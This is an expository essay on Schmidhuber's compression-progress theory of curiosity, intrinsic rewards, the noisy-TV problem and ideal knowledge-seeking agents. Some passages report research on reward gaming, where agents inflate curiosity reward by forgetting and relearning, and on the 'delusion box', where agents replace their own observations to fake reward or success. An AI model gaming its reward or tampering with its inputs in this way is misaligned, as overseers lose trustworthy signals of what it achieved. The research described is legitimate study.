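# Compression Progress and Curiosity as a Universal Value, and the Noisy-TV Problem

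## Curiosity as a reward and the concepts it rests on

Artificial curiosity is a branch of machine learning in which a program earns reward for learning about its surroundings, whether or not the knowledge helps with any task. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on such programs since 1990, argued in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) that data is interesting to an observer for as long as the observer is still learning to compress it, that is, to store it in fewer bits. He applies this principle to infants at play, physics, music, painting, jokes and machines. Some people have gone further and proposed compression progress as a goal for intelligence in general.

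An obvious way to make a program curious is to reward it whenever it fails to predict what happens next. But a program rewarded this way can keep scoring by watching static on a television, because each frame is unpredictable, even though it learns nothing. Researchers call this trap the noisy TV, and experimenters have seen real agents fall into it. Rewarding successful prediction fails too, because a program with its camera in a dark room can predict every image perfectly. Schmidhuber considers the dark room and the static equally boring. A curiosity reward therefore has to be based on something other than surprise or its absence.

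### Rewards from the task and rewards from learning

Reinforcement learning is trial and error with a score. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the usual set-up as a loop between an agent, which is the learning program, and an environment, which is everything the agent deals with. The agent receives an observation, a decision rule (the policy) picks an action, and the environment responds with a new observation. Along the way the agent collects a number, the reward. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected sum of rewards,

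$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Nobody tells the agent which action was right. It acts, a score comes in, and the algorithm makes the actions that led to good scores more likely.

Reinforcement learning works badly when rewards are very rare. In a maze with twenty two-way forks, where one wrong turn ends the attempt and only reaching the exit earns a reward, an agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. Every other attempt earns zero, which gives the algorithm nothing to learn from. This is called the sparse-reward problem, and many tasks have it. A robot arm, for example, may have to complete a long sequence of movements before it earns any reward.

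A designer can add hints, which are small rewards for steps in the right direction, but hints can teach the wrong behavior. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent given a bonus for touching the ball might learn to touch it over and over and ignore the match. Hints are provably harmless if the designer scores every state and rewards only the change in score, but someone still has to know in advance which states are promising.

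An intrinsic reward needs no such knowledge, because the agent computes it from its own learning or experience. The reward that comes from the task is then the extrinsic one. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the total at each step as

$$r_t = r_t^{e} + \beta\, r_t^{i},$$

with $r_t^{e}$ for the extrinsic reward, $r_t^{i}$ for the intrinsic one, and a weight $\beta$ that the designer sets. At $\beta = 0$ the agent cares only about the task. With no extrinsic reward at all, it runs on curiosity alone. One of the simplest intrinsic rewards is a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$ for entering a state for the $N$th time: a full point on the first visit, a tenth of a point on the hundredth.

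That bonus fades with familiarity, as a designer would want, but some others do not. Adding any intrinsic reward changes the problem the algorithm is solving, and *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a lasting bonus may keep the trained policy from being optimal for the task. Television static is the worst case, because a reward for surprise is as high on the millionth visit as on the first.

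### Why predicting and compressing are the same skill

Schmidhuber's proposal concerns compression, while most curious agents contain a world model, which predicts what the agent will observe. Compression and prediction are nearly equivalent, and a small example shows why.

In a town where half of all days are sunny, a quarter cloudy, an eighth rainy and an eighth snowy, a clerk could use two bits to record each day's weather, since two bits distinguish four cases. If the clerk knows these frequencies, writing 0 for sun, 10 for cloud, 110 for rain and 111 for snow lowers the average to 1.75 bits a day. Each code length equals $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability of that kind of day, so an event half as likely takes one more bit. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no code can have a lower average length than the entropy of the source, $H(p) = -\sum p \log_2 p$, which for this town is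 exactly 1.75 bits.

The probabilities here are convenient powers of a half, but arithmetic coding gets almost the same result from any forecast, as Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) explain in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1, gives each possible symbol a share as wide as its forecast probability, keeps the share of the symbol that occurred, and divides that share again for the next symbol. When they encode the word "AIXI", the first letter leaves the interval from 0 to 0.45, and the second narrows it to 0.09 to 0.36. The finished code is a binary fraction that identifies the last interval, which takes seven bits in this case. A symbol with a high forecast probability barely shrinks the interval, so it adds few digits to the code.

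A compressor can also be used as a predictor. If we append each possible next letter to a text and compress each result with a program such as gzip, the letter that adds the fewest bits is, in effect, gzip's prediction. Delétang and colleagues give a letter that adds $n$ bits the probability $2^{-n}$. Any lossless compressor therefore carries an implicit probabilistic model of its data, as *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) observes. The link is especially clear in language models because developers train them to minimize the average of $-\log p$ for the next piece of text, which is an expected code length.

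A wrong forecast costs a definite number of extra bits. If the true probabilities are $p$ and the model's are $q$, then, as *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024) sets out, the expected code length is

$$H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q).$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the model is right and positive otherwise. The clerk who uses two bits a day is in effect treating all four kinds of weather as equally likely. Of those two bits, 1.75 are entropy and 0.25 are divergence, the excess from not knowing the true probabilities.

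This formula explains the noisy-TV problem. The standard measure of how surprising an observation is, $-\log q$, is also the number of bits needed to store it, so an agent rewarded for surprise is rewarded for both terms. Learning can reduce the second term to zero, but the first remains. If each pixel of static is black or white at even odds, it takes one bit to store even under the best possible model, so the agent keeps earning reward however long it watches. A reward for compression progress counts only the bits saved by improving the model. Over a thousand days, the clerk who adopts the better code saves 250 bits on the same records, while no change of code saves anything on static.

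Even a more capable agent would be drawn to the static if it maximizes surprise. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) describe a machine whose alarm either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At startup, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspection and play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off a display, while play keeps the display showing random colors, generated by a rule the agent already knows. They prove that every policy with the highest discounted sum of surprise skips the inspection, however mild the discount. The agent has correct probabilities and plans perfectly, so the failure comes from the reward.

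### Description length and Kolmogorov complexity

The clerk's saving of 250 bits leaves something out. Whoever reads the records needs the table of codewords too, and the table takes up space. The description length of data counts both parts. In the notation of *Telling Cause from Effect using MDL-based Local and Global Regression* (2017),

$$L(D, M) = L(M) + L(D \mid M),$$

where $L(M)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model and $L(D \mid M)$ the number needed for the data once the reader has the model. The minimum description length principle, the subject of Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, treats learning as the search for the model with the smallest total. Suppose the clerk's table takes 40 bits. Over a thousand days it pays for itself several times over. Over a hundred days it saves 25 bits and costs 40, and the clerk should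 not bother. The same sum rules out a "model" that merely memorizes the records, since everything it saves in the second term comes back in the first.

Anyone who proposes to reward an agent for saving bits has to specify which bits count, because the choice can change the result greatly. Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its original size. When they included the parameters, at two bytes each, the figure rose to 1,408.9%. Another defensible method counts the training program instead of the parameters, because the receiver retrains the model from scratch as the data arrives.

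Description length depends on which models the observer can use. Kolmogorov complexity removes most of that dependence by allowing every program. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs the data, however long that program takes to run, and the choice of programming language changes it by at most a constant. The decimal digits of π, for example, are effectively random to a simple statistical learner, which can't beat random guessing when it predicts the next digit from the last few, but a very short program can generate them all.

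No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. If one could, a slightly longer program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a billion bits. That longer program would be a description of the string far shorter than a billion bits, which contradicts the string's complexity. Even if Kolmogorov complexity could be computed, it could not serve directly as a curiosity reward, because its value for a given piece of data never changes. An observer's best description of the data so far can shrink, so Schmidhuber defines interest relative to an observer with a particular compressor at a particular time. He keeps Kolmogorov complexity as the limit that no compressor can pass.

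### Uncertainty that learning can remove

Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world and which no amount of data can reduce, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance and can be reduced with more data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the examples of whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". A person may give even odds on both questions, but a dictionary can resolve only the second. A curious agent should seek out epistemic uncertainty and ignore aleatoric uncertainty, and Hou and colleagues define the noisy-TV problem as the failure to tell them apart.

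The distinction between them is less firm than their definitions suggest. Given the exact physical state of the coin, a good physicist could beat even odds, so *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that the distinction has a clear meaning only within a chosen model. Similarly, the digits of π can be pure noise to one learner and fully predictable to another.

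Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves the stronger result that uncertainty can be entirely epistemic by the field's standard measure and still never shrink with more data of the kind the learner has been getting. For example, every observation at one place might be a fresh coin flip, while every observation at another shows the same hidden bit. A learner that observes only the first place would learn nothing about the bit from a million observations, though a single look at the second place would reveal it. Young concludes that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on how the learner can gather data.

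A curious agent that moves around can change where its data comes from, and so can remove uncertainty that a passive learner cannot. But the agent cannot tell from a lack of progress whether it is facing true randomness or a pattern too hard for its world model, or is looking in the wrong place.

### Three claims that can come apart

Schmidhuber's principle invites three separate claims, and evidence for one may do nothing for the others.

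The claim about minds is that curiosity in people, and perhaps in other animals, is a drive for compression progress. Schmidhuber proposed testing this by asking people to predict sequences of events with learnable patterns and to report how rewarding they find it. If the claim is right, the reward should peak while their predictions are improving fastest and vanish once the predictions are perfect or have stopped improving. Studies of people provide direct evidence about this claim, but experiments with artificial agents provide only weak evidence, because a program that explores well using such a reward shows only that a mind *could* work this way.

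The engineering claim is that compression progress, or something close to it, is a good intrinsic reward for a machine. Schmidhuber argues for it from limited computing power. An ideal learner with unlimited time would discover whether curiosity is useful, but a real one may never get that far when task rewards are rare, so the designer should build the drive in. He assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help with the future, and openly sets aside the chance that curiosity might "kill the cat". The best evidence for the engineering claim comes from experiments that compare agents with and without the reward. Theorems also help, because they can establish what a perfect maximizer of a given reward would do in a given environment. With either kind of evidence, the conclusion depends on the environments and on what "good" means, since the agent that scores highest on the task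 may not be the one that has seen the most or that predicts best.

The value claim is that compression progress is good in itself, or at least a fit goal for any intelligence. Philosophers call being good in itself final value, and being good as a means to something else instrumental value. Schmidhuber's 2008 paper does not argue for the value claim. Its formal part assumes that compressing the history is good and should be done, which is reasonable when designing an agent but proves nothing about ethics. Experiments alone cannot settle the claim. Even if psychologists established that people love compression progress, it would remain open whether they are right to, just as a taste for sugar leaves open whether sugar is worth having. Settling the claim depends mostly on philosophical argument, including thought experiments about what a world would look like if something maximized compression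 progress without limit. Forecasts about superintelligent machines matter mainly to the version about goals, since a goal might be unfit because of what pursuing it would do to everyone else.

If language models that compress text better also prove more capable, that supports an assumption behind all three claims, that compression has something to do with understanding. But such comparisons measure how well a model compresses at one moment. Schmidhuber's reward depends on how fast its compression is improving, so a model that compresses very well but has stopped learning would receive no reward.

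## Schmidhuber's definition of interestingness as compression progress

In Schmidhuber's 2008 theory, a curious agent has two parts that learn. A compressor looks for shorter ways to store everything the agent has experienced, and a controller chooses the agent's actions. The controller receives reward when the compressor improves, so it learns to seek experiences that the compressor can still learn from.

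### From a stored history to a reward

The agent stores its entire history of observations, actions and rewards. Schmidhuber calls this data "holy" because the agent has nothing else to learn from. He estimates that a human brain might have room for a lifetime of such data, though this doesn't show that brains store it all. He assumes $10^{10}$ neurons with $10^4$ synapses each, up to 6 bits per synapse, half of that capacity for raw data, and a life of $3 \times 10^9$ seconds. That leaves about $10^5$ bits for each second, enough for a movie of reasonable resolution.

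A learning algorithm then tries to improve the compressor. $C(p, h)$ is the number of bits that a compressor $p$ needs to reproduce the history $h$, including the bits that describe $p$ itself. Schmidhuber also offers a version that adds the logarithm of the running time, so that halving the time lowers the total by one bit. A program that takes 1,024 times as long then has to be more than ten bits shorter to count as an improvement. Under this measure, an observer can also make progress by finding a faster way to compute something it already knew.

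The reward is the number of bits saved. If $p_{\text{old}}$ is the compressor before a round of learning and $p_{\text{new}}$ the compressor after it, the controller receives

$$r_{\text{int}} = C(p_{\text{old}}, h) - C(p_{\text{new}}, h).$$

Both terms use the same history, because if the new compressor had to encode a longer history than the old one, the extra data could hide a real improvement. Some programs, such as gzip, never improve and so never earn this reward. *Coherence Progress*, by Schaul, Pape and colleagues, proposes a related measure of interestingness that works with a fixed compressor.

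The controller must maximize the sum of these rewards, which is hard for two reasons. A round of learning can take many steps, and the agent keeps acting in the meantime, so the reward may arrive long after the actions that made it possible. Also, an action that produces reward now will stop doing so once the compressor has learned all it can from the results.

The task can still be easy. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, gives the example of an agent that lives among red and blue boxes. Every red box holds a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box holds static. No pattern yields reward for long, but a box's color still predicts whether opening it will yield reward, so the controller only has to learn to open the next unopened red box.

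The theory specifies what the agent should maximize but leaves open the choice of compressor and learning algorithm. Schmidhuber describes a theoretically optimal controller, but no computer could run it in finite time.

### Beauty and interestingness

Schmidhuber uses the same bit counts to define beauty. Among patterns that an observer regards as comparable, the most beautiful is the one with the shortest description, given what that observer already knows. Mathematicians, for example, find beauty in short proofs. Without the restriction to comparable patterns, a blank canvas would count as more beautiful than any painting. But the definition leaves the observer to decide which patterns are comparable.

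The 2008 paper gets the sign of this definition wrong. Its text makes beauty proportional to the number of bits needed, which would make the longest description the most beautiful. The 2010 paper corrects this by making beauty the *negative* number of bits. If $C_t(D)$ is the number of bits that the observer needs for data $D$ at time $t$, then beauty $B$ and interestingness $I$ are

$$B_t(D) = -C_t(D), \qquad I_t(D) = \frac{dB_t(D)}{dt} = -\frac{dC_t(D)}{dt}.$$

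Interestingness is therefore positive while the description gets shorter and zero once it stops changing. A familiar melody can stay beautiful even when it is no longer interesting.

Earlier theorists of aesthetics, such as Max Bense, looked for an ideal ratio of expected to unexpected information in an artwork. Schmidhuber needs no such ratio, because in his theory the value of an experience depends on how much the observer is learning. The same object can therefore fascinate one person but bore both someone who knows it well and someone who can make nothing of it.

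### A coin, a constant and a biased source

Suppose an observer records 1,000 binary digits from each of three sources. The observer already knows that the first is a fair coin and that the second produces only ones. The third is new to the observer and produces ones 90% of the time. At first the observer treats the third source's digits as coin flips and uses one bit for each, then notices the bias and switches to a better code. A one now takes $-\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.152$ bits and a zero takes $-\log_2 0.1 \approx 3.32$ bits, so 900 ones and 100 zeros take about 469 bits.

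| Source | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Compression progress | Surprise from the next 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Known constant | about 0 | about 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New source, 90% ones | 1,000 | about 469 | about 531 | about 469 |

A reward for prediction error, measured here as surprise in bits, is highest for the coin, lower for the biased source and lowest for the constant. Compression progress rewards only the biased source, and only once, because the next 1,000 digits are encoded with the better code from the start.

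The description of the model also counts towards the total length. Stating how many of the 1,000 digits were ones takes about ten bits, which lowers the saving on the biased source to about 521 bits. Counting these ten bits also keeps the observer from finding false patterns in the coin. If the coin happened to land heads 512 times, a code fitted to that frequency would save less than half a bit on the data but need ten more bits to describe the model.

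The zeros in the table depend on what the observer knows at the start. If the constant were new to the observer, learning it would save nearly 1,000 bits. Even the coin could yield compression progress for a while. An observer who wrongly expected 90% ones would need about 1,737 bits to encode 1,000 fair flips, and would save about 737 of them by learning that the coin was fair.

### How much an agent can earn

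On a fixed history, the rewards for successive improvements add up to a simple total. If the compressor passes through versions $p_0, p_1, \dots, p_T$, each intermediate description length appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and what remains is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[ C(p_{t-1}, h) - C(p_t, h) \big] = C(p_0, h) - C(p_T, h) \le C(p_0, h).$$

The agent's total reward cannot exceed the length of the description it started with, because no description is shorter than zero bits. The limit is in fact tighter, because no description can be shorter than the history's Kolmogorov complexity. Any agent that keeps studying the same data must therefore run out of reward.

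*Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a similar result for an agent scored on held-out data that it cannot choose or inspect. The reward is the fall in average prediction loss on that data, and the total reward always equals the overall improvement. If part of the data is random, that part can yield reward only until the model has learned the true probabilities, as with the 737 bits from the misunderstood coin.

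The result depends on penalizing the agent when its model gets worse. Suppose an agent gets 531 bits of reward for learning the biased source, forgets what it learned, and learns it again. Under the formula, it loses 531 bits when it forgets, so forgetting and relearning gains it nothing. If the designer ignores losses, the agent gets another 531 bits each time it relearns the source. In his informal summary, Schmidhuber mentions only rewards for bits saved, but his suggested formula, old length minus new length, also subtracts bits lost. When Mittal and Gupta trained models with and without this penalty, the reward without it exceeded the real improvement in all 20 runs.

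In Schmidhuber's theory the history also grows, and the agent influences what goes into it. Let $a_t$ be the number of bits that the data arriving at step $t$ adds under the compressor the agent has at that moment. If the agent starts with an empty history $h_0$, its total reward is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = C(p_0, h_0) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t - C(p_T, h_T).$$

Apart from the size of the starting model, the agent's total reward is the number of bits needed to store its data as it arrived minus the number needed to store the whole history at the end. The agent therefore has to find or make data that takes many bits to store at first and fewer later. A physics experiment can supply such data, but so could a machine that prints encrypted text and later reveals the key.

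This total has no fixed limit if the world keeps providing such data. If there is only a limited amount to learn, the intrinsic reward eventually stops, whereas rewards such as daily food do not.

Checking each new compressor against the whole history takes more computation as the history grows, so Schmidhuber's early systems used only recent data. He acknowledges that such a system may not detect that it has become worse on older data. The shortcut can badly distort the reward. In one of Mittal and Gupta's experiments, progress measured on the data the agent had chosen for training was about 40 times the progress on held-out data.

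### From prediction error to PowerPlay

Schmidhuber had been building curious programs for eighteen years before the 2008 paper. His 1990 system contained two neural networks. One predicted what the agent would observe, and the other chose actions and received reward in proportion to the first network's errors. He expected the errors to fall as the predictor learned, so that the agent would get less reward from each situation as it became familiar and would move on.

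In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) recognized that an agent rewarded for prediction error gets trapped by parts of the environment that are random, as in the noisy-TV problem, or too complicated for its predictor. He therefore proposed rewarding the expected *improvement* of the predictor.

In one design, an additional network learns to estimate how reliable the predictions are, and the reward is the change in that estimate. In another, the additional network learns how much the predictor's output will shift, on average, after a round of training, and the reward depends on this expected shift. The second design works well for coin flips because each head slightly raises the predicted probability of heads and each tail slightly lowers it. Once the prediction is near one half, these changes cancel on average, so the expected shift and the reward are both about zero.

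Schmidhuber tested a curious agent in a simulated world with 100 states, where some reactions were random and others fixed. The predictor's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration. This shows an advantage of directed exploration, but the experiment did not include the 1990 reward for prediction error, so it does not show whether rewarding improvement works better than rewarding error. The test also measured prediction error, so it did not count the bits needed to describe the model.

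A 1995 version rewarded information gain. In 1997 Schmidhuber turned to a betting game between two modules, which he called the left brain and the right brain. Either module can propose a program as an experiment and bet on its result. If the other module accepts the bet by predicting a different result, the system runs the program and the winner takes reward from the loser. A module can expect to gain only from a regularity that its opponent has not yet learned. Betting on a fair coin takes time but has expected winnings of zero, because neither module can predict the coin better than the other. Once both modules have learned a pattern, neither has a reason to bet against it. The game avoids the need to calculate how many bits the modules have saved, but it does not prevent them from forgetting old skills.

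*POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) prevents forgetting by making the agent prove its progress. PowerPlay searches for a new task together with a change to its own problem-solving program. It accepts the first pair it finds that passes three checks: the old program cannot solve the new task, the changed program can, and the changed program still solves every earlier task. Early tasks may be as trivial as copying an input, but they stop qualifying once the program can already do them. A new task may also be to solve an old one with less time or memory, which links PowerPlay to compression.

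This method is more practical than the general theory but cruder. Its basic version checks only whether a change passes, so a great discovery counts no more than a small one. It also always takes the easiest available step, even when a harder one would lead further. Schmidhuber warns against running a general version on an open computer network with control of physical devices, because the tasks it invents might conflict with what people want.

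With all of these methods, the agent can calculate compression progress only after learning, but it has to choose what to study beforehand. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, therefore define interestingness as *expected future* compression progress, and ask when past progress is a guide to it.

They imagine an observer who tries increasingly complex models of the same data and notes each time a model shortens the total description. Under two broad assumptions about where data comes from, the chance of another breakthrough roughly halves with each additional bit of model complexity that doesn't produce one. The size and number of earlier breakthroughs hardly matter. This suggests that an agent should return to whatever yielded progress most recently, whereas many practical systems favor whatever yielded the most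 progress.

The result depends on its assumptions. Herrmann and Schmidhuber find that if data that takes long to compute is rare enough, the observer should expect almost no further breakthroughs. Their proofs also concern ideal compressors, most of which would have to run longer than any physical computer could. But they saw the same trends in experiments on three simple kinds of universal computer.

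### Music, faces, jokes and science

Schmidhuber uses compression progress to explain a wide range of human pleasures. He argues that a listener choosing a song will avoid one they just heard ten times in a row, because they have nothing left to learn from it. They will also avoid one whose rhythm and tonality are completely strange, because they cannot find its regularities quickly enough. The best choice is a song with a new pattern they can find quickly. He suggests that Schönberg's twelve-tone music is less popular than pop because its structure is harder to detect, and observes that people who have studied it tend to like it more.

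These examples fit the theory, but they also fit the simpler idea that people enjoy moderate novelty. The Schönberg example has the further problem that people who already like such music are more likely to study it.

Faces illustrate beauty rather than interestingness. If a brain stores a typical face and records every other face by its differences from it, a face close to the typical one takes few bits to store and should look beautiful. Schmidhuber thinks many people prefer faces like their own because they see themselves in the mirror every day, which shifts their typical face toward their own.

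Schmidhuber has also made drawings to demonstrate the principle. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) describes how he drew a woman's face on three overlapping grids. To make the grids, he divided the sides of a square into 16 equal parts, joined some of the division points with straight lines, added finer lines halfway between existing ones, and flattened the result by a sixteenth. The grid lines fix the positions and shapes of the eyes, nose, mouth and outline. Another drawing, of a butterfly and a vase with a flower, consists entirely of arcs from circles that follow a simple rule of construction. He reports that some people find the face beautiful and that people who understand the rule behind the butterfly drawing tend to appreciate the drawing more.

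The face shows that an attractive drawing can have a short description, but Schmidhuber found this match between simple geometry and a pretty face only after hundreds of failed attempts, so it is not evidence that the short description makes the drawing attractive. A test would need many faces with known description lengths, rated by people who did not know the theory. The butterfly example is closer to a testable prediction, since an experimenter could explain the rule to a randomly chosen half of the viewers and compare their enjoyment with that of the rest.

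In the 2010 paper, Schmidhuber explains humor with a joke about the "Four Big F's" that drive living things: feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. The last word breaks the pattern, so it initially takes extra bits to encode. Once the reader sees how it fits, the description gets shorter, and the reader experiences that reduction as fun. Random words in the same position would be just as unexpected but would contain no pattern to discover, which explains why surprise alone is not funny. The theory does not explain why most compression is not funny either, such as working out the pattern in a bus timetable. Schmidhuber also compares laughter at jokes to the grin he noticed on his own face while learning to juggle, whenever he kept the balls in the air a little longer.

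Science is the most direct example of the definition. Newton's law of gravity is a short formula that lets us store many observations of falling objects in far fewer bits, and general relativity saves more bits by accounting for cases where Newton's predictions were slightly wrong. Schmidhuber calls an unusually large saving a discovery. He thinks artists seek compression progress too, but a scientist states the new regularity formally, while someone looking at a painting may feel the progress without being able to say what became simpler.

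None of these examples includes measurements of both how much people's descriptions shrink and how much pleasure they feel, so they illustrate the theory but don't test it. Schmidhuber can also answer many apparent counterexamples. For instance, people replay favorite songs long after they have learned every note. He can reply that such a song is still beautiful though no longer interesting, or that the pleasure comes from something the theory doesn't cover, as when a song recalls a first kiss. Both replies are reasonable, but a researcher would have to measure learning separately from enjoyment to know when they apply.

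Of the work Schmidhuber cites, a 2005 study by Baldi and Itti comes closest to testing his definition. It found that a measure of information gain, which is related to compression progress, accounted for certain patterns of human visual attention better than some earlier measures did. The result supports information gain as an account of where people look, but doesn't show whether they enjoy what they see.

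## What has been proved about curiosity based on learning

Many of the proofs about curiosity concern ideal agents, which draw perfect conclusions from their observations and plan without mistakes. These agents seek information gain, a measure of how much an observation changes an agent's beliefs. Two lines of work from 2026 examine when an observer should expect further compression progress and how much structure a learner with limited computing time can find in data.

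### Information gain from a coin

Let $\theta$ stand for whatever an agent does not know about its environment, such as the bias of a coin, and let $p(\theta \mid h)$ be its beliefs after a history $h$. If the agent takes action $a$ and observes $o$, its information gain is

$$g = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\theta \mid h,a,o) \,\|\, p(\theta \mid h)\big).$$

When curiosity is based on learning, an agent gets no reward for an observation that leaves its beliefs unchanged, however surprising the observation was. Statisticians have measured learning by the change in beliefs since the 1950s. *Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011) recounts that Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber combined this measure with reinforcement learning in 1995 so that an agent could aim for information it would receive several steps later.

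The agent cannot know $g$ before it acts, but it can work out the expected value,

$$\mathbb{E}[g] = H(O \mid h,a) - H(O \mid \theta,h,a).$$

The expected information gain about $\theta$ is the agent's uncertainty about the next observation $O$, minus the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if it knew $\theta$. If the agent already knows that a television shows pure static, these two uncertainties are equal, so the expected gain is zero.

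An agent that has yet to learn how a random source behaves does get a curiosity reward from it for a while. Suppose the agent considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely. The first flip then has an expected gain of about 0.28 bits. Sun and colleagues prove that after $n$ flips, the expected gain from another is always below $1/(2(n+2))$ nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. The total therefore grows only like half the logarithm of the number of flips. This is because $n$ flips determine the bias to within about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is like choosing among roughly $\sqrt{n}$ possibilities and so takes about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits.

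For 1,000 flips, this rule gives a total information gain of about 5 bits (an exact calculation gives 4.4), while the total surprise is about 1,000 bits if the coin is fair. By then, another flip is expected to yield less than a thousandth of a bit of information, so the agent would learn more from studying almost anything else. The expected gain never reaches zero, though, so an agent with nothing else left to learn would keep flipping.

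The bound holds for any sequence of flips, including ones that aren't random. Suppose the coin alternates between heads and tails, but the agent's model assumes that each flip is independent of the last. A very simple rule would predict every flip, but the agent will settle on even odds and lose interest, because information gain rewards only the learning that its model allows.

Information gain also adds up differently from compression progress. In one simulation, Sun and colleagues drew 1,000 samples from a source with three outcomes. The sum of the gains from single observations rose steadily, but the divergence between the agent's current and original beliefs went up and down, because some observations moved the beliefs back towards the original ones. Each such step still counts as a positive gain, whereas compression progress on a fixed history subtracts any bits lost. The single gains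 add up to the total divergence only in expectation, when the agent is planning ahead.

### The cost of planning for information

The most informative next action may not be the best one, because it can leave the agent somewhere with little else to learn. Sun and colleagues therefore define the value of an action with $\tau$ steps left as

$$q_\tau(h,a) = \mathbb{E}[g \mid h,a] + \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_{a'} q_{\tau-1}(hao,a')\Big],$$

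the expected gain now plus the most the agent can expect to gain afterwards, with $q_0 = 0$. They prove that an agent that always picks the action with the highest value collects as much expected information as possible in the time it has.

The exact calculation has to consider every sequence of actions and observations, so the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of steps. With two actions and two possible observations, planning 20 steps ahead involves about a trillion sequences. A faster method is to plan as if the agent's current estimates were correct and would not change during the plan, which turns the task into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Sun and colleagues prove that, in a finite environment where the agent can get from any state to any other, the relative difference between the values from this method and the exact values approaches zero as the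 agent gathers experience.

They tested the shortcut in a simulated world with 60 states. Each end had a cluster of five states with random transitions, and a corridor of 50 states, in which every move had a fixed result, connected the two clusters. In a typical run of 4,000 steps, the planning agent moved back and forth between the clusters and learned the most, especially early on. An agent that took the most informative next action also crossed the corridor but learned more slowly.

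A third agent received the same kind of reward but used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of actions from past rewards. It soon learned all it could from the corridor's first few steps, so it stopped entering the corridor and never left its first cluster. The reward was sound, but Q-learning could not adapt fast enough to a reward that changes as the agent learns.

### Ideal agents that seek knowledge

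Sun and colleagues' agent starts with a particular family of models. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* describes a more general agent whose only goal is to explore its world as well as possible, without a teacher to reward it. Agents of this type treat every computer program that could be generating their observations as a hypothesis, usually give shorter programs more weight, and try to rule out as many hypotheses as they can.

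Orseau's original agent seeks observations to which it assigns low probability. This works in a deterministic world, because an observation can be surprising there only if the agent is ignorant of something. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in deterministic computable worlds, which means that its prospects for gaining knowledge approach those of an agent that knew from the start how its world worked. The guarantee fails when the world includes randomness, and the agent "may stare at a detuned TV screen forever," as Orseau told Muehlhauser (2013) in the interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*.

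In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) fixed the agent by making it maximize expected information gain instead of surprise. They show that the new agent learns the true environment and does not treat noise as information. The fix matters only where there is noise, because the two goals are the same in deterministic worlds (*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, 2016).

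The repaired agent also avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. An agent that wanted only to predict its future perfectly might jump into a pit where every observation is the same, which is another form of the dark-room problem. A knowledge seeker has no reason to jump, because it would learn nothing more there. But it can avoid only the traps that its beliefs lead it to expect. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that if a reward-seeking agent's design guarantees that it will eventually act optimally in every computable environment, then, under an assumption about the environment it is in, it will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. Such a guarantee requires the agent to keep testing whether neglected actions might be better, and in a dangerous world one of those tests will eventually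 destroy or incapacitate it.

Another danger is that a clever agent might tamper with its own senses. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace its observations with the output of any program it likes. They consider four agents:

- An agent that seeks reward sets the box to show the maximum reward. If it expects to earn half the maximum honestly, it will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.
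- An agent with a fixed goal has the box display whatever observations would count as success.
- An agent that seeks correct predictions has the box produce a predictable sequence.
- An agent that seeks knowledge gains nothing from a program it wrote itself, because it already knows what the program will show. Using the box would also hide the outside world, where there is still something to learn.

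Ring and Orseau conclude that the knowledge seeker will not consistently use the box. They call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" because most fall short of rigorous proof. Their argument about the knowledge seeker concerns a version that already knows how its environment works, and they only expect the learning version to behave similarly. Their knowledge seeker is also of the older type, so resisting observations of its own making does not mean it would resist static.

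### When to expect another breakthrough

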